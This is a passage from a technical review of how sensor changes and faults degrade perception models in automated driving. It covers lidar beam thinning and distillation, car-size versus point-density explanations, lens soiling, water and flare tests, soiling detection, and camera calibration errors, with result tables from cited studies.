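2. Sort the points into beams. Real beams aren't evenly spaced and the angles are noisy, so the method uses a clustering algorithm, which looks for groups of similar angles. Assuming even spacing would break some scan lines into short pieces with the wrong beam number.
3. Work out how many beams to keep. If the two lidars cover different vertical ranges, the number is

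 beams to keep = (old vertical range / new vertical range) × beams of the new lidar

The Waymo dataset's main lidar has 64 beams over 20 degrees, and the nuScenes lidar has 32 over 40 degrees. To match the nuScenes beam density, the method keeps 20/40 × 32 = 16 of Waymo's beams. It then thins the points along each remaining beam. Waymo has about 2,258 points per beam and nuScenes 1,084, so the method orders Waymo's points by horizontal angle and keeps roughly every second one.

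The second half is *knowledge distillation*, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate the internal values of another, the teacher. The teacher trains on the full recordings. The student has the same design, starts from the teacher's weights and receives the thinned version of each scene. Its training error is

L = L_gt + λ × L_m

where L_gt is the usual detection error, L_m is the distance between the two networks' internal maps of the scene from above, and λ sets the weight of the imitation, here 1. The method compares the maps only in regions that the teacher proposes as possible objects, together with some background. For large reductions it halves the beams one step at a time, so the 32-beam student becomes the teacher for the 16-beam one. The finished student needs no teacher in the car and no extra computing time.

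Wei and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, whose lidar has 64 beams, by removing beams from the test scenes. This keeps the streets, cars and labels the same. The scores are for cars of moderate difficulty, found by a detector called PointPillars:

| Test data | Trained on all 64 beams | Trained on thinned data | Thinned data and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
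| 32 beams, half the points in each | 57.8 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 38.8 | 51.2 | 55.2 |

Training on thinned data helps more as the gap widens, from about 1 point in the first row to more than 12 in the last. Distillation adds another 2 to 4 points on the same sparse test data, so ordinary retraining had not used all the information in that data. Comparing retrained networks would therefore overstate the information loss, as with the 8-bit camera images, and the figure from the Bosch recordings may be too high for the same reason.

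Part of the extra gain comes from longer training, because the student starts from the teacher's trained weights. On 32 beams, starting this way raised the score from 67.0 to 68.7 without any imitation.

The opposite approach, filling in the missing lines, made detection worse. When Wei and colleagues interpolated extra lines for the 32-beam test data, the score fell from 65.9 to 54.6. With a small network trained to add the lines, it fell only to 62.6. Both methods added misplaced points that distorted the cars' shapes.

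A simpler method may work about as well as distillation. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors without a teacher network, randomly keeping only every second beam 30% of the time and every fourth beam 20% of the time. On KITTI with 16 beams, this raised PV-RCNN's score for cars from 54.1 to 71.6, close to the 72.7 of a network trained on 16 beams alone. Its pedestrian score rose more, from 27.1 to 51.6, so training on dense data had left it especially bad at finding people in sparse data.

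For SECOND, another detector, random deletion scored 65.3 on cars and distillation 65.1. In the tests between Waymo and nuScenes, distillation kept a lead of about two points, but Wei and colleagues had also trained on a larger part of the Waymo data. In the KITTI tests, random deletion sometimes reproduces the test pattern exactly, as Eskandar and colleagues acknowledge. Such a match would be rare when a fleet changes to a new generation of lidar.

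The same study suggests why missing scan lines degrade detection. Many lidar detectors divide space into small boxes called voxels and calculate features only for those that contain points. KITTI's scan lines are about 0.43 degrees apart on average, or 7.4 cm on an upright surface ten metres away, so every 10 cm high voxel on the back of a car at that distance contains at least one line. With half the beams, the lines are 14.8 cm apart and about a third of those voxels are empty. If the voxels were 12.5 cm high, only about a sixth would be. Eskandar and colleagues trained three detectors with different voxel heights and found that taller voxels raised scores on 16-beam data by 3 to 7 points and changed them little on 64-beam data. A voxel height chosen for one lidar can therefore affect how well the detector works with its replacement.

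All nine detectors that they trained on 16 beams scored higher on 64, as the older network did in the Bosch recordings. The upgrade in this test is an easy case because it keeps the existing lines and vertical range and only adds lines in between. The simulated upgrades, which also moved the lines, gave poor results. Eskandar and colleagues likewise describe a change in vertical field of view as considerably harder to handle than a change in the number of beams. Dirt on a lidar's cover also removes points, but not in the regular pattern of deleted beams, so these tests provide little evidence about its effects.

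### Point density or car size

Most research on lidar domain shifts takes detectors trained on one public dataset and applies them to another, and researchers disagree about why performance drops. Wei and colleagues adapted a version of the SECOND detector from Waymo to nuScenes. They started with ST3D, an existing method that retrains a detector on its own predictions for the new dataset. With ST3D alone, the detector reached an average precision (AP) of 35.9, based on how well predicted boxes matched real ones seen from above. Adding distillation raised this to 42.0, and the team concluded that point density is the key factor.

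According to Wei and colleagues, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) had instead attributed the drop in performance mainly to differences in car size, and proposed adjusting the sizes in the training data to match the new region. If this is right, much of what looks like a sensor problem comes from differences in the scene.

Each conclusion fits the datasets behind it. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, list the average labelled car in each dataset:

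| Dataset | Width | Length | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (Germany) | 1.62 m | 3.89 m | 1.53 m |
| nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) | 1.96 m | 4.64 m | 1.73 m |
| Waymo (United States) | 2.11 m | 4.80 m | 1.79 m |

These tests count a car as found only if the predicted box and the real one overlap by at least 70%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector from Waymo locates a KITTI car perfectly but draws a box of average Waymo size around it. Seen from above, the overlap is

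(1.62 × 3.89) / (2.11 × 4.80) = 0.62

and the car counts as missed. For an average nuScenes car the result is 0.90, and the car counts as found. Between Waymo and KITTI, size alone can thus turn a correct detection into an error. Between Waymo and nuScenes it seldom will, which leaves more room for density to matter.

Zhang and colleagues also scored each dimension separately, with a stricter overlap threshold of 85%. When PV-RCNN moved from Waymo to KITTI, it scored 89.0 for the height of nearby cars and 73.9 for their length, but 12.1 for their width, the dimension in which the two datasets differ most. On nuScenes, it scored highest for width.

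Many detectors start from an *anchor*, a template box of typical size, and predict corrections to it. To repair the size error, Eskandar and colleagues changed only the anchor's size, after training. SECOND's score for cars on KITTI rose from 16.4 to 66.8, which indicates that the network had already been finding the cars. The same change raised the score on nuScenes only from 18.7 to 21.3. The team used labels from the new dataset to help choose the anchors, so the result is more useful for diagnosing the error than as a finished fix.

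Density has good evidence of its own. Wei and colleagues thinned the Waymo training data in stages and tested the resulting detectors on both datasets, again with boxes seen from above:

| Waymo training data | AP on Waymo | AP on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 67.7 | 32.9 |
| 32 beams | 64.7 | 37.4 |
| 16 beams | 57.0 | 40.1 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 53.2 | 40.7 |

Each step made the training data less detailed and the detector worse on Waymo, but better on nuScenes. The cars stayed the same size throughout, so the improvement must come from the closer match in point pattern. The same team found that density matching alone didn't work well between KITTI and nuScenes because car size mattered too much. Combining it with a size correction raised AP from 7.9 to 21.9.

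Comparisons across datasets can't settle the disagreement, because the scenes and labels change along with the sensor, as they did in the camera comparisons. The labels alone can cause large differences. In *MDT3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023) point out that the boxes for cyclists in KITTI include the rider, while those in ONCE, a Chinese dataset, contain only the bicycle. KITTI also labels only objects in front of the car. CenterPoint trained on ONCE scored 43.0 on KITTI, close to the 47.4 it scored when trained on KITTI. When trained on KITTI and tested on ONCE, it scored 9.9, compared with 60.2 when trained on ONCE. Both tests involved the same two lidars, so the change of lidar alone is a poor explanation for such uneven results.

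The number of lidar points on a car depends on the scene as well as the sensor. Cars in ONCE average 424 points from a 40-beam lidar, while cars in KITTI average 253 from a 64-beam one. Soum-Fontez and colleagues explain that ONCE's cars are generally closer because the dataset was recorded on narrow streets in dense cities. When a study sorts datasets by points per car, the order therefore depends partly on street width.

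In the Bosch recordings, both lidars scanned the same cars at the same moment, so car size, street width and labelling can't explain the gap in detector scores. Changing the lidar alone can evidently lower a detector's score by a fifth. The recordings can't show how much car size alone affects the score. Measuring that would require driving the same lidar in two countries and using the same labelling rules in both.

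The dispute also matters in practice, because a remedy for one cause can fail on the other. In the simulated scenes, where all the lidars scan identical cars, the size adjustment changed nothing and ST3D added at most half a point to the score on 32 beams. On KITTI with 32 beams, ST3D lowered PointPillars' score from 65.9 to 57.6. Wei and colleagues think the difference in density disrupts the self-training, presumably because a detector that misses many cars in sparse data then labels them as background.

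### Lidar layouts and solid-state scan patterns

Vehicles increasingly carry several lidars, whose placement varies with the vehicle's shape. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) compares two layouts used at TIER IV, a Japanese developer of self-driving software. The company's robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and 16-beam lidars around it. A single roof lidar would leave its bus with large blind spots, so the bus has 40-beam and short-range 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and front corners. Both vehicles recorded data in Japan, and all the labels followed the same rules.

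On the same bus test data, CenterPoint scored 53.1 when trained on the taxi's 21,000 frames and 62.0 when trained on the bus's own 13,000. The 8.9-point difference is therefore a reasonable estimate of the mismatch. The information loss remains unknown because the two vehicles didn't record the same scenes.

Some of the 8.9 points may also come from differences in the traffic each vehicle recorded. The taxi-trained detector did worst on buses, scoring 36.4, while a detector trained on both vehicles' data scored 86.6. But adding the bus's recordings also raised the score for buses in the taxi's data, from 49.7 to 66.4, so the bus's recordings probably contained better examples of buses as well as a different point pattern.

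Training on both layouts at once raised the average from 58.6 to 63.3 on the taxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 on the bus. Further training for each vehicle separately raised the averages to 64.7 and 65.6. This step worked slightly better when Tanaka and colleagues updated only the middle layers of the network, which combine features across space, but the advantage over updating every layer was about half a point, too small to rely on much without repeated runs. Recordings from an old layout can therefore still be useful for a new one if the training includes some of each.

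*GBlobs* (2025) also attributes poor transfer to the sampling patterns created by beam count and vertical field of view. But it tests detectors by training them on one existing dataset and running them on another, so its results can't separate the effect of sampling patterns from differences in car size or labelling either.

All the real lidars in the comparisons so far sweep the scene in roughly horizontal lines, but some newer ones don't. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) contrasts spinning lidars, which spread points evenly over 360 degrees, with oscillating ones, which follow a snake-like path and produce denser but less evenly spread points within a limited field of view. It says this difference could create a domain gap for cars that share lidar data with one another, but doesn't measure it.

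In their simulated scenes, Fang and colleagues included an arrangement of six solid-state Livox lidars, whose scan path looks more like a rosette than a stack of lines. When CenterPoint was trained on the spinning 64-beam lidar, its score fell from 78.0 to 62.2 on this arrangement, less than half the loss on the 32-beam spinning lidar. When trained on 16 beams, it scored only 20.4. An unfamiliar scan path seems to do less harm than a large change in density, at least for this detector.

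A real Livox lidar would probably be harder for the detector than the simulated one. The real sensor's scan path covers new directions from one frame to the next, so a parked car returns different points in each frame. Fang and colleagues left this out to simplify the simulation. Deleting lines to match the new sensor isn't an option here either, because its scan pattern has no fixed lines.

Lidars also differ in the intensity values they record. Wei and colleagues gave their detectors only the coordinates of each point, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues left intensity out because each dataset encodes it differently. Omitting intensity makes transfer between datasets easier, but a production detector may well use it, for example to recognise reflective signs. If a new lidar records intensity on a different scale, such a detector could perform worse even with an identical beam pattern, and tests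 that use only coordinates would not reveal the loss.

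## Physical tests of dirt, water and stray light

*Soiling* is any deposit on a lens or sensor cover, such as mud, dust, water or ice. The fault-injection experiments imitated soiling in software, which may not accurately reproduce how a real deposit bends, blocks and scatters light. Physical tests avoid that risk, but they can only approximate a comparison between clean and dirty lenses, because nobody can record the same moment through the same lens in both states.

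### How deposits and stray light change an image

A water droplet on the glass acts as a small extra lens. Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, distinguish droplets from falling rain, which hides parts of the scene but hardly distorts it. For each image position (u, v) inside a droplet, their simple model calculates which point of the scene appears there:

x = u + R × B and y = v + G × B

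R and G describe how strongly the droplet bends light horizontally and vertically, and B is its thickness. Most of the light still reaches the sensor, but in the wrong place and out of focus. A droplet also squeezes a wide view into a small area. Earlier research that Porav and colleagues cite found that motion inside a droplet is a twentieth to a thirtieth as fast as in the rest of the image.

Mud usually blocks light instead of bending it. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) call soiling opaque where nobody can tell what lies behind it, and transparent where the scene looks blurred or deformed but its colours remain recognisable. They also saw opaque water quite often.

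The effect of a speck depends on its size relative to the lens opening. Light from a distant point arrives as a bundle as wide as that opening. The lenses that Porav and colleagues used have an opening of about 3.2 mm, so a speck of dirt 1 mm across, close in front of the lens, blocks at most

(1 / 3.2)² ≈ 10%

of the bundle. The camera records a faint, blurry shadow. A speck 4 mm across can block the whole bundle.

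*Flare* is light from a bright source that reflects or scatters in the optics and lands in the wrong part of the image. The survey *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023) describes two main patterns. Scattering produces lines or rays around the source, while reflections between lens surfaces usually produce polygons shaped like the lens opening. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a study of spacecraft cameras, describes simulations that place these reflections on a line through the light source and the centre of the image. The reflections therefore move within the image when the camera turns, whereas dirt stays in the same place.

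Every extra surface makes flare more likely. *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) notes that protective filters increase the chance of flare and that coatings and hoods don't always remove it. For a car camera, the windshield is another such surface. A dirty lens flares more than a clean one because grease and dust scatter additional light.

Scattered light lowers contrast because it adds roughly the same amount of brightness, V, to light and dark areas alike. If two neighbouring areas have brightness A and B, their contrast becomes

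contrast = (A − B) / (A + B + 2V)

A dark coat with a brightness of 20 in front of a road with a brightness of 40 has a contrast of 0.33 without stray light. If a film of dirt scatters light that adds 100 to both, the contrast drops to 0.08. Software could subtract a uniform veil, so part of the harm is mismatch. But the extra light also adds random noise and can saturate the sensor, and subtraction can't undo either. The same film may be barely noticeable under a cloudy sky, so testing dirt in even light doesn't cover driving towards a low sun.

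### One wet lens and one dry lens

Porav and colleagues recorded nearly the same view with and without water in front of the lens, using two synchronised cameras 29 mm apart. The cameras sat behind a chamber with two compartments and clear acrylic panels. One compartment stayed dry, and in the other a nozzle sprayed water that formed streaks and drops 1 to 8 mm across. The team drove around Oxford, recorded about 50,000 image pairs and aligned the two images in each pair. They labelled the road markings in 500 of the test images.

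The team then used a network trained on dry images to find the road markings. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and labelled markings overlap divided by the area covered by either. The team repeated the test with computer-generated drops on the dry Oxford images and on two public driving datasets. For Cityscapes, the network assigned every pixel to a class such as road or car, and the score is the average IoU over the classes.

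| Test images | Dry | Wet | Wet, after retraining with wet images | Wet, after software removes the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, real water | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.544 |
| Oxford, simulated drops | 0.594 | 0.287 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| CamVid, simulated drops | 0.551 | 0.279 | 0.405 | 0.444 |
| Cityscapes, simulated drops | 0.692 | 0.405 | 0.611 | 0.651 |

Real water lowered the score by a third, and retraining recovered only about a fifth of that loss. The retrained network detected more of the markings (81% instead of 63%), but a slightly larger share of its detections was wrong.

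Removing the water from the images first worked much better than retraining. Porav and colleagues trained a second network on the image pairs to predict the dry image from the wet one. With these predicted images as input, the road-marking network, which had been trained only on dry images, recovered three quarters of the lost performance. Information loss can therefore account for at most about a quarter of the drop, rather than the four fifths that the retraining result alone would have allowed.

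Simulated drops on the same streets did more damage than the real water, but retraining recovered 83% of the loss. The difference in damage is hard to interpret because the amounts of water may not have matched. The hand-labelled images with real water were all in the test set, so the retraining probably relied on simulated drops or automatic labels, which may explain the difference in recovery. If so, a developer who both trains and tests on simulated drops will greatly overestimate the protection against real ones.

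In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář and colleagues object that rain hits a moving car's lens in hard splashes, which the apparatus's slow dripping doesn't reproduce. The water-removal network processed only about one full-size image per second on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, and a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. Newer hardware would reduce the delay, but the network would still be filling in what it can't see. It can plausibly continue a lane line behind a drop, but it could also paint empty road over a pedestrian.

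### Why paired clean and dirty images are scarce

A spray chamber works for water but not for mud, dust or ice. The supplier Valeo recorded such soiling with its fisheye cameras, which are mounted on the outside of cars for parking and slow driving. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The researchers put a random pattern of one substance on the lens, sent drivers out for a while and then repeated the process. Covering cities, countryside and motorways this way is hard. The recordings also have no clean versions for comparison, so researchers can't use them to measure how much harm the dirt did. Labelling is difficult too, because the dirt has blurry edges that annotators can only outline roughly.

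The team therefore added artificial dirt to clean images. Their basic method uses CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn clean images into dirty ones and another to turn them back. An image that passes through both should look like the original, and this requirement replaces matching pairs. CycleGAN alters the whole picture, however, so a further network locates the dirt in the generated image. Software blurs the resulting outline into a mask m, which runs from 0 for clean to 1 for fully covered, and combines the two images:

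result = (1 − m) × clean image + m × generated image

A more advanced version, DirtyGAN, generates the shape of the dirt first. It encodes outlines of real dirt as short lists of numbers, mixes two of these lists and decodes the mixture into a new outline. CycleGAN then changes only the pixels inside that outline. Gradually changing the mixture could imitate moving drops.

Most people without expert knowledge couldn't distinguish the artificial dirt from real dirt, but a network could. A network trained to find dirt using only generated images scored 47.4 on real images, compared with 74.0 for one trained on real images. Training on both raised the score to 91.7. The generated images evidently add useful variety but can't fully replace images of real dirt.

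To measure harm, Uřičář and colleagues used 10,000 images from WoodScape, Valeo's public fisheye dataset, each in a clean version and one with artificial dirt from the basic method. They trained one network on each version to assign every pixel to a class, then did the same with Cityscapes. The scores are IoU averaged over the classes, in percent:

| Dataset | Trained clean, tested clean | Trained clean, tested dirty | Trained dirty, tested dirty | Trained dirty, tested clean |
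|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | 56.6 | 34.8 | 48.2 | 52.1 |
| Cityscapes | 38.1 | 26.6 | 38.0 | 35.5 |

On WoodScape, retraining recovered 13.4 of the 21.8 lost points, about 60%. On Cityscapes it recovered almost all of them, which is surprising because the dirt blocks the view. One reason may be that the labels came from the clean versions and so covered even hidden areas, which means the network could learn to guess them from their surroundings. Uřičář and colleagues report such guesses and call them less reliable. Guessing works well for road and sky, but the surroundings of a mud stain don't show whether a child is behind it. The paper also describes dirt as an extra class that counts as background, so it isn't clear how the scores treat hidden pixels. Training on dirty images also lowered scores on clean ones by a few points.

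### Wet and dirty windshields in production cars

*Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested four whole cars, all 2020 models: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. A nozzle above the windshield sprayed one litre of water a minute while the wipers ran. According to the trade magazine *Automotive Testing Technology International*, the water didn't reach the road or the tyres. The test therefore changed the sensing chain but left the scene almost untouched, whereas real rain would have changed both.

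In the lane-keeping test, each car drove four times at 45 mph (72 km/h) with the driver's hands only lightly on the wheel. With spray, the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs, and the Tiguan left the lane every time. AAA doesn't report a matching count for dry runs alongside this figure, but even without spray the Enclave weaved from side to side and the RAV4 left the lane once.

In the braking test, the cars approached a soft dummy of a stationary car. AAA excluded the Tiguan because its emergency braking uses only radar. For the dirt condition, the team dipped a stamp with a random pattern of spots into a mixture of dirt and insects and pressed it on the glass in front of the camera. The table gives collisions out of runs:

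| Car and speed | Clean and dry | Spray | Dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 25 mph (40 km/h) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Santa Fe, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| RAV4, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Enclave, 35 mph (56 km/h) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Santa Fe, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| RAV4, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

AAA reports collision rates with spray of 17% at the lower speed and 33% at the higher one. The lower-speed rate is 20% if the total excludes two runs that the team cancelled to protect the car. Five of the six collisions involved the RAV4, and the other two cars did no worse with spray than without it. The RAV4 collided in five of six wet runs and none of eight dry ones. If spray made no difference to it, that result would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, or about 1% after adjusting for picking one car out of three.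 This is good evidence that water on the windshield can cause one production system to fail, but weak evidence about cars in general.

In the RAV4's worst collision, at 22 mph, the car gave its warning 40 metres from the dummy and began braking at 23 metres, about the same distances as in the dry runs. Braking from that distance should have stopped it in time on a dry road. Perhaps the camera stopped detecting the dummy during braking and the system reduced the braking force. A test that recorded only the first detection would have counted this run as a success.

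Dirt had no measurable effect. None of the cars hit the dummy, and lane keeping was about as good as with clean glass. The small number of runs limits what this can exclude. If each run had a collision probability of 22%, a series of 12 runs without a collision would still happen one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

AAA also calls its conditions moderate and didn't test denser patterns. Small spots that each block only part of the light should have little effect. All the tests were in daylight, away from sunrise and sunset, so they didn't include the low sun that would make the same dirt scatter the most light.

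### Flare and low sun

Apart from crash investigations, most evidence on how flare affects perception models consists of individual pictures. *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources* (2023) shows a detector that missed a motorcycle behind a streak of light and mistook reflections for a car and a traffic light. *FlareX* (2025) shows detectors that missed bicycles and motorcycles or confused one with the other. In both papers, detection improved after software removed the flare. The information must have survived in those pictures, so the errors were due to mismatch. But both papers use the pictures to illustrate their methods for removing flare, so the examples don't show how often such errors happen or how often removal fails.

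*PaniCar* (2025) examines flare from the lights of emergency vehicles and calls its effect on object detectors underexplored. It notes that earlier studies mainly measured picture quality, used steady street lamps and single images, and didn't use the specialised cameras of driver-assistance systems. Single images are a particularly poor guide to the effects of flashing lights. If flare lowers a detector's confidence in every other frame, that confidence can repeatedly fall below the planner's threshold, so the vehicle it detected disappears and reappears.

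Measuring the effect of low sun would require images of the same scene with and without sunlight entering the optics. Two adjacent cameras, one behind a small shade, could provide these, much as the wet and dry lenses did in Oxford. The result would still depend on the camera setup, because hoods, coatings and windshield angle all affect how much stray light reaches the sensor.

### Contaminated lidar covers

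A deposit on a lidar's cover weakens the signal twice, since each pulse passes through it on the way out and again on the way back. If the deposit lets through a share τ of the light, the received power from a surface at distance r is proportional to

τ² / r²

A film that transmits 70% of the light reduces the returning power to 49%, because the light crosses it twice. The lidar can then detect the same surface only up to 70% of the original distance. Distant and dark objects disappear first because their returns were already close to the detector's limit, while a nearby car may look normal. Mud can block some directions completely and leave others clear, which produces a hole in the point cloud instead of evenly thinned scan lines.

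Droplets can also add false points to a lidar scan. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes public-road recordings in which rain produced many such points close to the sensor. Water and dust also weakened the signal, so the lidar returned fewer points overall. The study uses such recordings to develop a quality score for point clouds. Like a soiling detector, this score measures the state of the data rather than how many vehicles a perception model misses.

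Recordings in rain also can't isolate the effect of water on the sensor cover, because drops in the air reflect laser light too, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists wet asphalt as a cause of missing returns from the ground. A controlled test would have to wet only the cover, as AAA did with its windshields. It would also need a detector retrained on the wet recordings, because a detector can probably learn to ignore false points near the sensor more easily than it can learn to replace missing ones.

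### Detecting soiling and washing it off

Carmakers don't have to make a perception model work through mud if the car can remove the mud. *SoilingNet* describes a washer that sprays the lens with warm water, which also melts ice. Some systems add an air blower to clear the remaining drops. Washing after a false alarm uses up water and briefly leaves drops on a clean lens.

To decide when to wash, software divides the image into tiles and classifies each one. Earlier systems gave a tile the label of its most likely class and started the washer when most tiles weren't clean. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, point out a flaw in this. A tile with values of 47% for clean, 35% for opaque, 13% for semi-transparent and 5% for transparent gets the label clean, although soiling accounts for more than half. They therefore train a network to estimate the *coverage* of each class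 directly:

coverage = pixels of that class in the tile / all pixels in the tile

The typical error was about 0.1 for each class. The team also tested ordinary classification on about 187,000 tiles, with these results:

| True class | Classified as clean | Transparent | Semi-transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Transparent | 1% | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Semi-transparent | 1% | 12% | 70% | 17% |
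| Opaque | 1% | 2% | 9% | 89% |

The network classified only 58% of transparent tiles correctly, but it mistook hardly any of them for clean. Its errors were mostly about how much the soiling blocked the view, which matters less for the washer than for a system that has to decide whether to trust the image. Das and colleagues say that annotators also struggle to tell the two see-through classes apart.

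A film too thin for annotators to notice is more worrying. They label the affected tiles clean in both the training and test data, so missing the film doesn't lower a network's score. The film could still affect perception networks, which often depend on fine detail.

Networks that tend to avoid false alarms miss more soiling. *SoildNet* (Das, 2019) compared several small networks for the limited computing power of a car's chips. The one with the fewest false alarms flagged less than 1% of clean tiles as soiled, but it let 19% of soiled tiles pass as clean and found only 29% of the transparent ones. The final design found 60% of transparent tiles and 93% of opaque ones. It let only 6% of soiled tiles pass, but flagged 4% of clean ones.

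These figures may be too favourable. Das and colleagues took one frame every half second from short videos, and dirt often stays in place for much longer. If frames from the same video ended up in both the training and test data, the network could recognise a stain it had seen in training. Artificially altering the training images lowered the scores, and the team suggests that without those changes the network was memorising a dataset with little variety.

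Several harmless things also resemble dirt. Das and colleagues found that clouds and sun glare were often mistaken for opaque soiling, and *SoilingNet* reports that motion blur at high speed can look like transparent soiling. If an image has 16 tiles and each has a 9% chance of a false alarm, about 78% of clean images would contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent. A system might therefore wait until most tiles look dirty before it triggers the washer. But then mud that covers seven of the 16 tiles wouldn't trigger it, even if those tiles show the road ahead.

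A car with a dirty lens can still use the clean parts of the image. Das proposes running the other algorithms only on clean tiles, and *SoilingNet* suggests lowering the confidence of results from soiled regions. This is straightforward for older algorithms that process each part of an image separately. But a neural network combines information from across the image, so a stain in one corner could change its output elsewhere. In 2019, Uřičář and colleagues wrote that nobody had studied how such networks respond to partial soiling.

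Coverage is also an imperfect measure of harm. *Let's Get Dirty* shows a large water drop in front of a bus. The detector still found the bus, but the network that marks the road surface failed badly in the same area. How far to reduce confidence should therefore depend on the task as well as the amount of dirt. To decide that, engineers would have to measure how many objects each network misses as coverage rises. The studies of soiling detection instead report how well software finds dirt.

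The washer cannot reach some contamination. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists dust on the image sensor itself, which leaves fixed dark spots, and salt and humidity that corrode the seals. Water can then enter the housing and short-circuit the electronics.

Operators can also stop driving. Zhang and colleagues report that the University of Michigan took its automated Mcity shuttle out of service whenever rain or snow required the wipers to run continuously. The rule is easy to apply and would have excluded the conditions in AAA's spray test, but it doesn't cover mud or dust on a dry day.

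## Perturbation tests of calibration and timing

A calibration or timing error can make the car misplace objects even when dirt and stray light have not degraded the image. Researchers can easily simulate these errors by changing the stored calibration or pairing an image with a lidar scan from a different moment, but they can just as easily choose errors far larger than a real car is likely to have.

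### From small angles to large distances

Suppose a camera sits at height H above a flat road and sees the point where another car's tyres touch the ground. If that point lies at an angle θ below the horizon, its distance is

Z = H / tan θ

For a camera 1.5 m above the road and a car 50 m away, the angle is only 1.72 degrees. A pitch error of 0.2 degrees turns this into 1.52 or 1.92 degrees, and the calculated distance becomes 57 m or 45 m. For small errors, the distance is wrong by about

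ΔZ ≈ (Z² / H) × Δθ

with Δθ in radians. Halving the distance therefore cuts the error to a quarter, about 1.5 m at 25 m. A yaw error, which points the camera too far left or right, grows only in proportion to distance. At 60 m, an error of 0.5 degrees shifts an object sideways by 0.52 m. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side, so the shift uses up more than half of it.

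Errors in the intrinsic calibration have similar effects. If y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point, and f is the focal length in pixels, the estimated distance is fH / y. A 1% error in focal length therefore changes the estimate by 1%, or half a metre at 50 m. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 3.5 pixels in the stored image centre acts like a pitch error of 0.2 degrees. *MapLightning* (2026), a study of networks that draw road maps from camera images, describes intrinsic values as generally stable in use. It perturbs only the extrinsic values, as do the other calibration tests in this section.

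### Why networks inherit the problem

Instead of relying on this geometry, a network that estimates distance from a single image could recognise a car and judge its distance from its apparent size. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which method the MonoDepth network had learned by pasting objects, mostly cars, into KITTI images. When they changed an object's size and vertical position together, as happens with a real car, the estimates were about right. When they changed only the position, the network still estimated the distance, though slightly too high. Changing only the size did not affect the estimate.

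A network that works this way needs the camera's pitch, which it can either treat as fixed or estimate from the image. Van Dijk and de Croon compared the true horizon with the horizon implied by the network's depth estimates. If the network fully corrected for pitch, the implied horizon would move one pixel for each pixel the true horizon moved. It moved 0.60 pixels in ordinary KITTI images, where slopes and the car's suspension shift the true horizon by up to about 10 pixels. In images cropped to imitate pitch changes of up to two or three degrees, it moved 0.71 pixels. The network also corrected too little for roll, the sideways tilt of the camera.

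If the figure of 0.71 also held for a pitch error of 0.2 degrees, the estimated distance to a car 50 m away would still be wrong by nearly 2 m, instead of about 6 m. But the experiments covered only one network, and van Dijk and de Croon left open whether others behave the same way.

### Moving the camera

Wear, damage or inexact installation can leave a camera out of position, and a company may also want to use one network in several types of vehicle. In a doctoral thesis, Pineiro Monteagudo observed varied camera mounting positions in recordings from Verizon Connect and noted that standard research datasets lack this variety.

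In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) moved a simulated front camera while keeping everything else the same, and tested two networks that mark the positions of road users on an overhead map. Both networks lost accuracy quickly when the camera's pitch, yaw or height changed. For example, lowering the pitch by 10 degrees reduced one network's IoU by 17%.

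The errors depended on the network's design. After a yaw change, Lift-Splat-Shoot produced a map rotated by the same angle, so software could correct it by rotating it back. Changes in camera height had little effect on this network because it sums features over all heights. The other network, Cross View Transformers, receives the extrinsic values as an extra input, but it had learned not to use them because they never varied in the simulated training data.

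The team then trained the Cross View Transformers network on real recordings, whose extrinsic values did vary slightly, and tested it in a more realistic simulator. The table gives its IoU, which was 0.170 with the camera in its original position.

| Change to the camera | Correct new extrinsics | Old extrinsics | Trained on synthesised views, correct extrinsics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
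| Pitch −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.173 |
| 1.5 m along the car | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.174 |
| 0.2 m in height | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 m in height | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.214 |

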